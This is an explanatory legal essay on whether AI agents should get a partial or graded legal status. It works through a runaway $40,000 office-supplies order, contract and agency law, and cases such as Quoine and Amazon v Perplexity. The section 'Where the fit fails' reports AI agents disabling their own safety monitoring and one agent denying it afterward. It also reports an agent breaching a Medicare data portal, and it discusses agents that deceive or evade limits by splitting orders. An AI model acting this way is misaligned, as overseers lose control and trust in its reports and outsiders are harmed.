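# Graded legal capacity as a model for the status of AI agents

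## Legal capacity and its degrees

Legal capacity is the power to have rights and duties and to change them by one's own acts. Adults of sound mind have full capacity. Small children, adults under guardianship and companies with a narrow purpose have partial capacity, as slaves and married women once did. Several legal scholars have proposed a similar partial status for AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders or making payments, without a person approving each step.

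Suppose a firm lets an AI agent buy its office supplies, with a limit of $5,000 an order, and the AI agent orders $40,000 of laptops. The seller ships them, the firm refuses to pay, and the seller could resell returned laptops for only $34,000. Someone will lose $6,000, or much more if the laptops have disappeared. Some designs would also give the AI agent its own fund. A $10,000 fund would cover the $6,000 loss but only a quarter of the $40,000 price.

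Who bears the loss depends on what a court takes the AI agent to be. In *Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White considered how a court might treat software that behaves erratically. If the court treats it as a mere tool, the order is the firm's own. The firm owes $40,000, keeps laptops that it probably can't resell for more than the seller could, and may try to recover its loss from the designer. If the court instead asks what the seller could reasonably believe the firm had agreed to, the firm escapes an order that was obviously out of character, though a seller who never saw the $5,000 cap has a fair argument that this one was not. A court could also treat the software as a legal agent, meaning someone who acts for another (the principal) and can change the principal's legal position. The firm could then disown whatever went beyond the authority it gave or seemed to give, and the seller would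 lose $6,000 with nobody to sue except perhaps the designer. The seller could sue the software for overstepping only if it were also a legal person, and the suit would be worth bringing only if the software owned something, which is why the fund matters. Chopra and White thought personhood unnecessary for this purpose because the lesser solutions were adequate.

### Having rights and using them

A legal person is a human being or body that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties in its own name. Usually it can own property, sue and be sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the two kinds that lawyers recognise: natural persons, who qualify by being human, and juridical persons, such as companies, which have whatever rights and duties legislators give them.

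Legal status involves two separate capacities. Capacity to hold is the ability to have rights and duties at all. Capacity to act is the ability to change one's legal position by one's own acts, for instance by contracting. German lawyers call them *Rechtsfähigkeit* and *Geschäftsfähigkeit*. French lawyers make the same distinction between enjoying a right and exercising it (Mocanu 2022, *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*).

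An infant has the capacity to hold but not the capacity to act. She can inherit a house, and her representative can sign a lease or bring a lawsuit in her name. The legal theorist Visa Kurki argues in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that talk of an infant's duties is shorthand for the duties of whoever represents her at the time. If the house comes with a yearly tax, the duty to pay it therefore falls on her representative. Similarly, a statute that gave an AI agent duties but no way of performing them would in effect place those duties on some person behind the agent, and it should name that person.

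A seventeen-year-old can make a contract, but it is often voidable, meaning that it has effect until the protected party cancels it. A void contract never has effect. If a two-year-old taps "buy" on a laptop, there is no contract, but if a seventeen-year-old does, a common-law court will usually hold the seller to the sale unless the teenager cancels it. If the $40,000 order were void, the laptops would go back and the seller would lose $6,000. If it were voidable by the firm, the firm could keep the laptops if prices rose and return them if prices fell, while the seller waited for its decision.

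Legal capacity can increase in small steps between infancy and adulthood. Kurki's example is the Finnish law on membership of a religious community. Until a child is twelve, the custodians decide. From twelve, nobody can enrol or withdraw the child without the child's written consent. From fifteen, the child may join or leave if the custodians consent in writing, and an adult needs nobody's permission. Kurki calls the power to block a change a negative competence. A dependent competence is the power to make a change that someone else must approve or can veto or cancel, and an independent competence is the power to make a change alone. An AI agent would have a dependent competence if its orders above $5,000 took effect only when a manager approved them.

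An adult under guardianship keeps everything she owns, but a guardian decides some or all of her affairs for her or with her. A company can hold rights from the start of its existence but can act only through human beings, and it is still considered a full legal person.

### The traditional view and the bundle theory

On the traditional view, a legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties, and everything else is a thing. In a 2015 case about chimpanzees, a New York judge called this division "binary" and "all-or-nothing". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites the remark in support of the traditional view.

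Kurki argues that the sorting fails on real cases. American law before the Civil War treated slaves as things for most purposes but as persons when punishing them for crimes. In 2014 another New York court refused rights to a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear duties. By that reasoning, infants would not be persons either. Kurki also imagines a woman who can own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity to hold rights, but it would be odd to call her a legal person.

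His alternative, the bundle theory, treats personhood as lawyers often treat ownership, as a cluster of separable positions, which he calls incidents. An infant has all the passive incidents, which include protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being property, standing in court, and the possibility of being the victim of a crime. The active incidents are legal responsibility for what one does and the power to use the other incidents without a representative, above all by contracting. Adults and companies have all or nearly all of the incidents. Something with only a few may be a person for a limited purpose, or may have some rights without being a person.

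Degrees of legal capacity are easy to describe in these terms because a drafter can go through a list of incidents instead of answering yes or no. Virginia's legislature, for example, gave delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". On the traditional view, a literal reading of that makes the robots legal persons, and bicycles too, because the same statute also gives them rights. On the bundle theory, the robots have almost none of the incidents; a driver who crushes one, for instance, presumably compensates its owner.

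For AI systems Kurki proposes three scales, and the laptop order can sit at any point on each.

| Scale | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assets and debts | The $40,000 is simply the firm's debt | The AI agent has the $10,000 fund, and the firm can revoke it | The fund is permanently out of the firm's reach |
| Power to act | The order counts as the firm's own | The order stands unless the firm cancels it | The order stands whatever the firm thinks of it |
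| Responsibility | The firm answers for the order | The AI agent answers in some cases and the firm in others | The AI agent answers in virtually all cases |

A legislator can choose a different column in each row, though some combinations make little sense. If an AI agent were fully responsible but had no separate assets, the seller would have a claim against something that owns nothing, which Chesterman calls "an empty formality".

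Kurki accepts that this flexibility leaves the boundary of personhood vague. Mocanu compares the problem to the old puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap. If rights are removed from a bundle one at a time, no single removal ends personhood, so any threshold looks arbitrary. She suggests a gradient instead, modelled on colour mixing, where the result depends on which components go in as well as how many. An entity's place on the gradient would depend on its function, and it could be a person for some purposes only. Her example is the German idea of partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), a status with only the rights and duties that a function requires, each added for a stated reason. Full personhood, by contrast, grants all rights and duties at once, and anyone who wants to leave one out has to justify the omission.

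Mocanu presents the gradient as a first sketch. It still leaves room for thresholds but makes them matter less. A court can decide the laptop case without knowing whether a fund plus a power to order supplies is "enough" for personhood. The threshold becomes a practical problem when another statute uses the word "person" and a court has to decide whether that includes the AI agent. A drafter can deal with this by listing the statutes that apply to the agent.

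Alexander and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that hybrid statuses create contradictions. They distinguish three categories: objects; fictional persons, such as companies, whose rights legislators can revoke; and non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights legislators cannot revoke. Their main example of a contradictory hybrid is slavery, which made people property in some respects and persons in others. The objection applies strongly to an AI agent that a firm owns but that also has, say, a right not to be deleted. It applies much less to a small set of revocable commercial powers, because those fit entirely within the category of fictional persons. Even for that category, Alexander and colleagues insist that a fictional person is an arrangement among existing people, who supply its will.

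*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, does not accept that condition. They would take the bundle apart as needed, as in "sanctionability without suffrage", and they focus on AI agents whose owner is dead or untraceable. Their model is the ship, which a court can arrest and sell to satisfy a judgment when the owner does not appear. Alexander and colleagues read suits against things as a way to reach absent owners that gives the thing itself no rights. The dispute is therefore about AI agents that no person or firm answers for. Both camps could describe a limited status for the office-supplies agent, which has a firm behind it.

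### Why a status is partial

Legislators and courts have limited legal capacity for different reasons, and whether a rule carries over to AI agents depends on the reason for it.

One purpose of limiting legal capacity is to protect the weak. Minors can cancel their contracts at the seller's expense because young people need the protection. An AI agent has no savings to lose. If the firm could cancel the agent's laptop order on the same ground, the rule would protect a business that chose the software and set the spending cap itself, and a drafter would need another argument for making the seller bear the cost.

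Graded legal capacity has also been used to control subordinated people. Roman law let a master give a slave a fund to manage, the *peculium*, which also capped the master's liability for the slave's contracts. English law treated husband and wife as one person, "and the husband is that person", in Blackstone's words as Chesterman quotes them. German jurists defined partial legal capacity in the 1930s, and Mocanu records its use to disenfranchise Jews before courts applied it to the unborn and to companies still in formation. The peculium could easily be adapted to software, and if the software has no interests, nobody would be in the slave's position. Chesterman still thinks the law of slavery is a poor basis for argument. The liability cap most needs a drafter's attention, because it favours the deployer (the company that puts the AI agent to work) at the counterparty's expense.

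The remaining reason to limit capacity is to keep an instrument to its purpose. Under the doctrine of *ultra vires*, a company's acts beyond its stated purposes have no effect. The rule holds the company to what its founders set it up to do and its investors put money into, rather than protecting it from its own weakness or subordinating anyone. This is the closest match for AI agents, since a limit such as "office supplies, up to $5,000 an order" already reads like a company's statement of purpose. A drafter would also inherit the doctrine's practical weakness. Mocanu remarks that companies word their purposes so broadly that a challenge rarely succeeds.

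### What AI agents now do in trade

AI agents find products, fill in payment details and check out. According to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), orders from AI agents at online shops in the company's network grew from a tiny base to 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season in the last week of November 2026. The average order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is around 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Banks have found personal AI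 agents working inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Michelle (2026), in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, describes how several large American banks now warn customers that they may have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes.

None of these AI agents is a legal person. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that every legal system that has ruled on the question classifies AI systems as objects. Chesterman adds that trade does not require them to be anything more, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States already validates contracts made by software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a November proposal for registering AI agents and checking their authority in real time, assigns every obligation to a legal person and bars agents whose ownership is unclear from the register.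 It leaves open whether legislators should one day recognise AI agents as persons.

### The drafter's choices

Anyone who drafts a partial status for AI agents, or has to judge someone else's draft, faces these choices, roughly in this order:

1. Does existing contract and agency law already settle the laptop order? If so, a new status may add nothing.
2. Which rights and duties should the AI agent have, and what is the reason for each?
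3. What exactly holds them: the trained model, one running copy of it, or an entry in a register?
4. Must the AI agent first pass a test of competence, and who sets it?
5. Which of its contracts bind, and are the others void or voidable?
6. Who supervises it, and with what power to approve or cancel?
7. Does it have a fund, how large is it, and who pays the debts that exceed it?
8. Would a company with a narrow purpose do the same job?

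## Checking what contract and agency law already do with AI agents

Before designing a new status, a drafter needs to know how the law treats the laptop order today. Programs placed orders long before anyone spoke of AI agents, and legislators chose to treat whatever a program does as an act of the person who uses it. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has more detailed rules, but American lawyers do not formally apply them to software.

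### Contracts that nobody read

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and a program can form one with a person. The Act calls such a program an electronic agent, meaning any automated tool that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. An AI agent that orders office supplies fits the definition. A contract normally requires intent, and the drafters explain in their comments that here the intent comes from programming the machine and using it.

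Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic order to a person if the order was that person's act. One of the drafters' examples is a company computer that issues purchase orders, within set parameters, when stock runs low. The office-supplies agent is a modern version of that computer, but it exceeded its parameters, and the Act has no special rule for that. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 40 instead of 4 at a checkout that gives no chance to correct it. A firm whose own program made the error must rely on the general law of mistake.

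The drafters called the electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own", but added that artificial intelligence might one day let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They left the courts to adapt the law if that happened. Congress was more cautious in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under the Act, nobody may deny a contract effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not specify when an action is attributable.

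The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to answer that in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only where a legislature enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, the counterparty cannot rely on an action if both the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. In the laptop case, the $5,000 cap suggests that the firm did not expect a $40,000 order. But the test is what the firm could reasonably have expected, and every published case of an AI agent ignoring its limits makes it harder to argue that the firm could not have expected the order.

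None of these texts gives the software any rights or duties. Under them, the firm is a party to the contract and the ordinary law of mistake governs the rest, though that law is itself hard to apply to programs.

### Whose knowledge counts

In April 2017, thirteen trades on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange swapped Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The dispute led to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), still one of the fullest on what a party can know when its program does the trading.

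Quoine ran the exchange and supplied most of its orders through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. When Quoine's staff changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, it lost its price data, and fewer orders remained on the exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether could no longer cover their loans, and it bought Ether for them at the best price available. Most of the remaining sell orders came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program defaulted to a price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether when it lacked market data. The market rate at the time was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

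Quoine pleaded unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a court undo a contract when one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. They could do this because both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The judges asked whether B2C2's programmer had written his code knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They counted whatever he learned up to the moment of contracting. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect his firm, so the trades stood and Quoine was in breach of contract. In any case, the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the deal.

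Quoine had asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the trades. The majority refused because the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave them no chance to review a trade before it went through. Jonathan Mance dissented. According to the Singapore Law Review, he would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have seen that a fundamental error had occurred.

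The office-supplies firm has a weak case under the majority's reasoning. Its mistake was about how its own software would behave, and if the seller's shop is automated too, nobody there knew of any mistake. Mance's test would help the firm if its account showed only paper and toner orders for three years.

The majority's method may not suit AI agents well, because the judges stressed that the programs before them could only do what the programmer had told them to do. The people who train a language model have no view about any particular sale, so a court would learn almost nothing from their state of mind. It would do better to look at the deployer, who wrote the instruction and set the limits, and the majority also counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". Even so, suppose the seller's AI agent records in its log that the $40,000 order looks like an error and accepts it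 anyway. A human sales clerk's suspicion would count against the seller, but under the majority's test the log entry might not, because no human had read it.

### Chatbots and shopping assistants

In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after the trip. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia read this defence as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected it. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The ruling binds no other court, and it concerns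 bad information, not a contract that software made without permission. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite the case as a warning of where legal personhood for software could lead, since a deployer would like to have a separate entity between itself and the customer.

The most important American ruling on AI agents that act for users online came in August 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that shops in the user's own Amazon account. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate next. Amazon had told Perplexity not to access its site, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. A district court granted an injunction in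 March, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it.

The statute punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word as referring to persons. Because the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", they had to decide which human being or company had used it to get in, and they decided it was the user. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, and the judges were reluctant to read a criminal statute in a way that might make ordinary shoppers accomplices. In September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

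The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on one set of facts. They left open tort claims, Amazon's right to regulate its customers through its terms of service, and cases in which a developer has more control over the assistant. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), warns developers that they face more risk if their AI agent does not go through the user's computer. For contracts, the ruling is only suggestive. It would be odd to hold that the user accessed the store but someone else made the purchase.

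### The laptop order under agency law

These rulings all depend on finding a person behind the software. Under agency law, it also matters what that person allowed and what the other side could see. The standard American statement of agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, on which courts often rely. Suppose for now that its rules covered the office-supplies agent.

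The relationship starts when the principal and the legal agent both consent to the legal agent acting on the principal's behalf and under its control. The legal agent then has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an assistant whose boss hands over a document at 3 p.m., says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx although UPS would have cost $100. The assistant has authority to do this because the choice was reasonable, even though the boss never mentioned a courier or a price.

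The agent had no actual authority to place the laptop order, because nobody could reasonably read "office supplies, up to $5,000 an order" as permission to spend $40,000. If the firm had written only "keep the office equipped", the agent might have had authority, especially in a week when eight new employees were starting.

If the AI agent lacked actual authority, the seller needs to show apparent authority. It has to prove that it reasonably believed the firm had approved the order, and that this belief came from something the firm itself said or did. The agent's own claims about its powers, such as "I am authorised to spend $50,000", do not count unless the firm stood behind them. A business account with a $50,000 credit line or a record of large orders that the firm had paid for would be good evidence for the seller, while a string of $300 orders for paper would weaken its case.

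Agency law also has rules for a legal agent who hides the principal. As Desai and Riedl explain, a seller who thinks the legal agent is buying for itself may hold it to the contract, because the seller could judge only that agent's solvency. Online, the seller usually knows the customer's name but not that software is placing the order. A central issue in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was that Perplexity's assistant did not identify itself. A seller who sees an ordinary order from the customer's own account has little reason to ask about authority, so its belief that the order was authorized is easier to defend.

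An order placed without any authority can still bind the firm if the firm later approves it, which is called ratification. If the firm learns what happened and hands the laptops out to its staff, it has ratified the order and owes the full price. It cannot keep ten laptops and send back the rest, because ratification must cover the whole transaction. The firm must know the important facts when it approves, and the seller may withdraw before then. Businesses do this without calling it ratification. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive honoured the prices its AI tools had misquoted to customers.

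The rule of imputed knowledge would close the gap left by the Singapore judges. A principal counts as knowing what its legal agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact matters to the legal agent's work. The seller would therefore be treated as sharing its AI agent's suspicion about the $40,000 order, even if no employee had read the log. Deciding what an AI agent "knows" is harder, and a Delaware bill would settle part of that question by presumption.

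If the firm is not bound, the seller can bring a claim against the legal agent. Someone who contracts in another's name implicitly warrants that he has the authority to do so. If he lacks it, he owes the seller what the deal would have been worth, here $6,000, the difference between the price and the resale value. This claim is useless against software with no assets.

Employer liability covers harm outside contracts. A firm is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. For this purpose, an employee is a legal agent whose principal has the right to control how the work is done as well as what it should achieve. With Perplexity's shopping assistant, the user sets the goal but Perplexity's servers choose the steps, which points to the developer as the employer. The Ninth Circuit left the question open, declining to say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

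The table compares this analysis with the simpler view in the electronic-contract statutes, on which the order is the firm's own act.

| What happened | The order is the firm's own act | Agency rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| The seller saw a normal account and no cap | The firm owes $40,000 | The firm owes $40,000 (apparent authority) |
| The order was far out of pattern | The firm owes $40,000 unless it proves that the seller should have noticed a mistake | The firm owes nothing unless the seller proves that its belief was reasonable |
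| The seller knew of the $5,000 cap | The firm can probably escape for mistake | The firm owes nothing |
| The firm kept the laptops after learning the facts | The firm owes $40,000 | The firm owes $40,000 (ratification) |

The two approaches differ seriously only in the second row, mainly over who has to prove what. Even there, a middle outcome is possible, because an American court that releases a party for mistake can make it cover the other side's losses from relying on the contract. Under section 122 of the German Civil Code, whoever cancels a declaration for mistake must generally compensate the person who trusted it. The laptops would go back and the firm would pay the seller about $6,000. It is less certain whether a bad decision by software is the kind of mistake that allows cancellation, since the software sent a message it had been set up to be able to send.

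### Legal agents without full capacity

Agency law already has a graded status. Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, any person can ordinarily be given the power to affect someone else's legal position. The person's own capacity affects only what they owe the principal or the counterparty. A sixteen-year-old shop assistant can therefore sell a $2,000 bicycle and bind the shop to the sale, although she could cancel if she bought the same bicycle for herself.

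German law has the same rule. Under section 165 of the Civil Code, a representative's limited capacity does not impair what he declares on the principal's behalf. A child under seven can carry a message but cannot represent anyone. Under section 179, a minor who exceeds his authority owes the counterparty nothing unless his own legal representative had agreed to his acting.

The reasoning behind these rules carries over well to software. The shop chose the assistant and benefits from her sales, so it bears the risk of her inexperience, and the law protects her by not making her liable for the debt. That protection has no purpose for software, but the reason for making the shop bear the risk still applies. German law also leaves the loss with the counterparty when a fifteen-year-old agent exceeds her authority, which answers the common objection that software should not be treated as a legal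 agent because it could not pay if it did the same.

But section 3.05 begins with "any person", and the Restatement requires a principal or legal agent to be an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. A comment on that definition describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody foresaw, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other faulty instrument. On this view the firm's AI agent is an instrument and, unlike a sixteen-year-old, cannot be a legal agent.

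The comment is twenty years old, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, thinks that descriptions of software as a machine that only follows its programming are out of date, because AI systems can now withhold information and deceive. These abilities are a good reason to worry about AI agents, but they do not show that the agents can have obligations to anyone. A legislator could apply the agency rules without declaring the software a person, by enacting that a deployer is bound by its AI agent as it would be by a legal agent with the same instructions.

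### Where the fit fails

Desai and Riedl, a professor of business law and a computer scientist, compare AI agents with legal agents and conclude that it is a mistake to equate them. Their first reason is that agency requires both parties to consent, and software does not consent. That is correct, but a legal agent's consent explains why he owes duties to the principal, not why the seller is protected. Under the Restatement's definition, an "agent or other actor" can have apparent authority, and in Germany a principal grants the power to represent him by a one-sided declaration that the representative need not accept. A drafter can therefore use the rules on authority without pretending that the software consented.

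Loyalty is a much bigger problem. A legal agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the private companies that build them do have interests. Suppose the office-supplies agent always picks a seller that pays its developer a 3% commission. A human buyer who secretly took that commission would have to hand it over to the firm. In this case the commission went to the developer, which is not the firm's legal agent and has probably disclaimed all responsibility in its terms of service.

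An AI agent's mandate is often a single vague sentence. Kolt's example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. It leaves open which platform to use, what to sell and which methods are forbidden. Human agents get vague instructions too, and the Restatement requires them to infer reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. That works because they share most of the principal's background assumptions and expect to be held responsible for a bad guess.

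Three incidents that came to light in 2026 suggest that AI agents do not reliably do the same. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases that the company disclosed in October. In both, an AI agent treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents later denied doing so. OpenAI thought that over-persistence might be the cause but had no explanation that satisfied it. Under agency law, the agents clearly lacked actual authority, because no reasonable employee would read a routine instruction that way. The cases are harder to reconcile with Desai and Riedl's view that a developer can require software to report to its principal "with little room to disobey". If an AI agent's account of its own conduct can be false, a court will need logs that the agent cannot alter.

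The third incident harmed an outsider. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The law of authority is of little use here because the scheme had made no deal with the AI agent and had formed no belief about its powers. The scheme needed prompt notice and someone to sue. Employer liability would make OpenAI liable only if a court were willing to treat software like an employee. Otherwise the scheme would have to prove that the company itself had been careless, or rely on a statute about data or computer misuse.

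### What the critics would do instead

Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl would make AI agents into legal agents. Both use agency law to identify what can go wrong when someone acts for someone else, then look for different remedies.

Desai and Riedl put most of their trust in the technical channels of online trade. Programs usually deal with each other through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed sets of requests that one system accepts from another. A seller can set its API to require the buyer's identity and the AI agent's spending limit, and to refuse everything else. They note that agency law never achieved this much, because it relies on legal agents to be honest about their powers. In the laptop example, if the order had included the $5,000 cap, the seller's system would have rejected it, and a seller that ignored the cap could not claim apparent authority.

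Their argument that an AI agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation is less convincing. Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon by controlling a browser in the customer's account, over Amazon's objections. Amazon could refuse particular orders or try to detect the assistant, but the assistant did not depend on an API that Amazon controlled. Technical limits work where both sides want them, and agency law can then cover the remaining cases by treating a published cap as notice of the agent's limits.

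Developers already train models to behave in line with human values. To make AI agents loyal, Desai and Riedl would also train them to follow a legal agent's duties, above all the duty to avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from computer science. They would also have AI agents explain themselves, both after a mistake and before acting, so that the user can stop or reverse a step. These measures might well reduce the number of bad orders, but they give the firm no claim when the training fails, and the developer that does the training also earns the commission.

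Kolt also discusses a stronger possible rule, a presumption of disloyalty that the AI agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions served the user. In a lawsuit the burden would have to fall on a company, and the developer is the natural choice because it knows who pays it. Kolt argues more broadly for new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability, so that the interests of people other than the user count, outsiders can see what AI agents are doing, and someone is responsible for the harm. Desai and Riedl criticise this as too general to give engineers anything to build. That is a fair criticism from an engineering standpoint, but a rule about who pays for harm does not have to tell engineers what to build.

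### Speed and opacity

Kolt argues more broadly that agency law gets weaker as AI agents get faster and harder to understand. The law manages human agents by rewarding, watching and punishing them. Neither money nor prison motivates software by default, and a developer that trained its AI agents to care about their own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. A person cannot follow a system that works at many times human speed, and slowing it enough to be followed would remove most of the reason for using it. Other AI systems can monitor it, but they may fail in the same ways. The principal's last resort is to end the relationship, but that may be expensive if the business depends on the AI agent, and it does not undo what the agent has already done.

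Delegation adds to this, because an AI agent can start further AI agents to do parts of its job. In agency law, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the office-supplies agent leaves the search for laptops to a second AI agent, the rule on consent can still help to decide whether the firm is bound. But the first AI agent cannot bear responsibility for the second, so that responsibility can fall only on the firm or a developer.

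Most of this concerns the relationship between the principal and its own AI agent. The rules that decide disputes between the firm and the seller hold up better, because they depend on what the firm said and did and on what the seller could reasonably believe. A court can apply them without knowing what went on inside the software. The software's opacity also matters little for actual authority if the court asks how a reasonable person would have understood the instruction, rather than what the AI agent believed. The rules become hard to apply when both sides are automated and no human formed any belief about the deal.

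Speed is harder to deal with. Suppose the AI agent had placed eight orders of $5,000 within a minute, each within the limit, instead of one order of $40,000. A human buyer who split a purchase this way would know he was evading the limit, and a court would deny him actual authority, but eight different sellers would each see a normal order and have a good claim to be paid. The firm would owe $40,000 and have no one to recover it from. Ratification is also harder to establish because it requires knowledge. A firm that receives a thousand order confirmations a day may not read any of them, so its silence is weak evidence of ratification until the invoices arrive. The firm can protect itself by adding a daily limit to the limit per order, and a legislator could require one, without creating a new legal status for AI agents.

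When software replaces a human agent, agency law loses the defendant who pays the seller if the agent lacked authority. A fund held by the AI agent could replace that defendant, as could a rule that every deployer warrants its AI agent's authority. Under that rule, the firm could refuse the laptops but would owe the seller $6,000, so it would have a reason to make the cap visible to sellers before the AI agent placed its first order. The rule would take a sentence or two of legislation and would not require the AI agent to own anything. It fails when the deployer is bankrupt or cannot be found, which is when a separate status for the AI agent would be most useful.

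## Choosing the rights and duties to grant

A legislator who wants a separate status for AI agents needs to specify what it includes. Most proposals draw on six items: owning property, making contracts, suing, being sued, owing duties and being protected.

Each right or duty would change something in the laptop case. If the AI agent can own property, it holds the $10,000 fund itself, out of reach of the firm's other creditors. If it can contract on its own account, it owes the $40,000 instead of the firm. If it can contract only for others, its order binds the firm, as a legal agent's would. If it can sue, it can claim over broken laptops, though a human would have to instruct the lawyer. If it can be sued, the seller can still bring a claim after the firm has gone out of business. If it owes duties, it breaks the law itself when it misstates its spending limit. If it is protected, other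 people owe duties concerning it, such as not deleting it while the seller's claim is pending.

Some rights are useless without others. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that contracts are worthless to an AI system that cannot keep what it earns. Duties depend less on other grants, since a court can order software shut down even if it owns nothing.

Proposals usually leave out voting and free speech. The Future of Life Institute, in *Should AIs be people too*, distinguishes a "thin" personhood (owning, contracting, suing and being sued), which it ascribes to companies and rivers, from a "thick" one that includes political rights. American companies don't fit neatly into the thin category, because the Supreme Court protects their political spending as speech. A drafter who wants the thin version should therefore list the specific rights instead of referring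 to "the rights of a corporation".

Protection is the hardest item to place. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Leibo and colleagues cite this as a status that serves a community's relationship with the river and does not depend on whether the river is conscious. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that bodies of water are not legal persons, even if a legislature declares them so, because they are not valuable for their own sake and so cannot hold claims against anyone. A drafter can often avoid the dispute by putting the duty on a person. For example, "The deployer must keep the AI agent and its logs for two years" protects the seller's evidence without giving the AI agent a right.

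### Adding rights instead of subtracting them

German law offers a method for choosing which rights and duties to grant. German courts apply partial legal capacity in cases where full capacity would go too far but some capacity is needed. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, the law professor Jan-Erik Schirmer proposes applying it to AI systems.

The unborn child is one of these cases. Under section 1 of the German Civil Code, a human being acquires legal capacity at birth. But a child whose father dies during the pregnancy still inherits from him, because section 1923 treats a child already conceived as born. If a careless driver killed the father, section 844 lets the child claim the maintenance he would have paid. Both rights depend on a live birth. Each prevents a particular injustice, and a court can apply both without deciding whether a foetus is a person.

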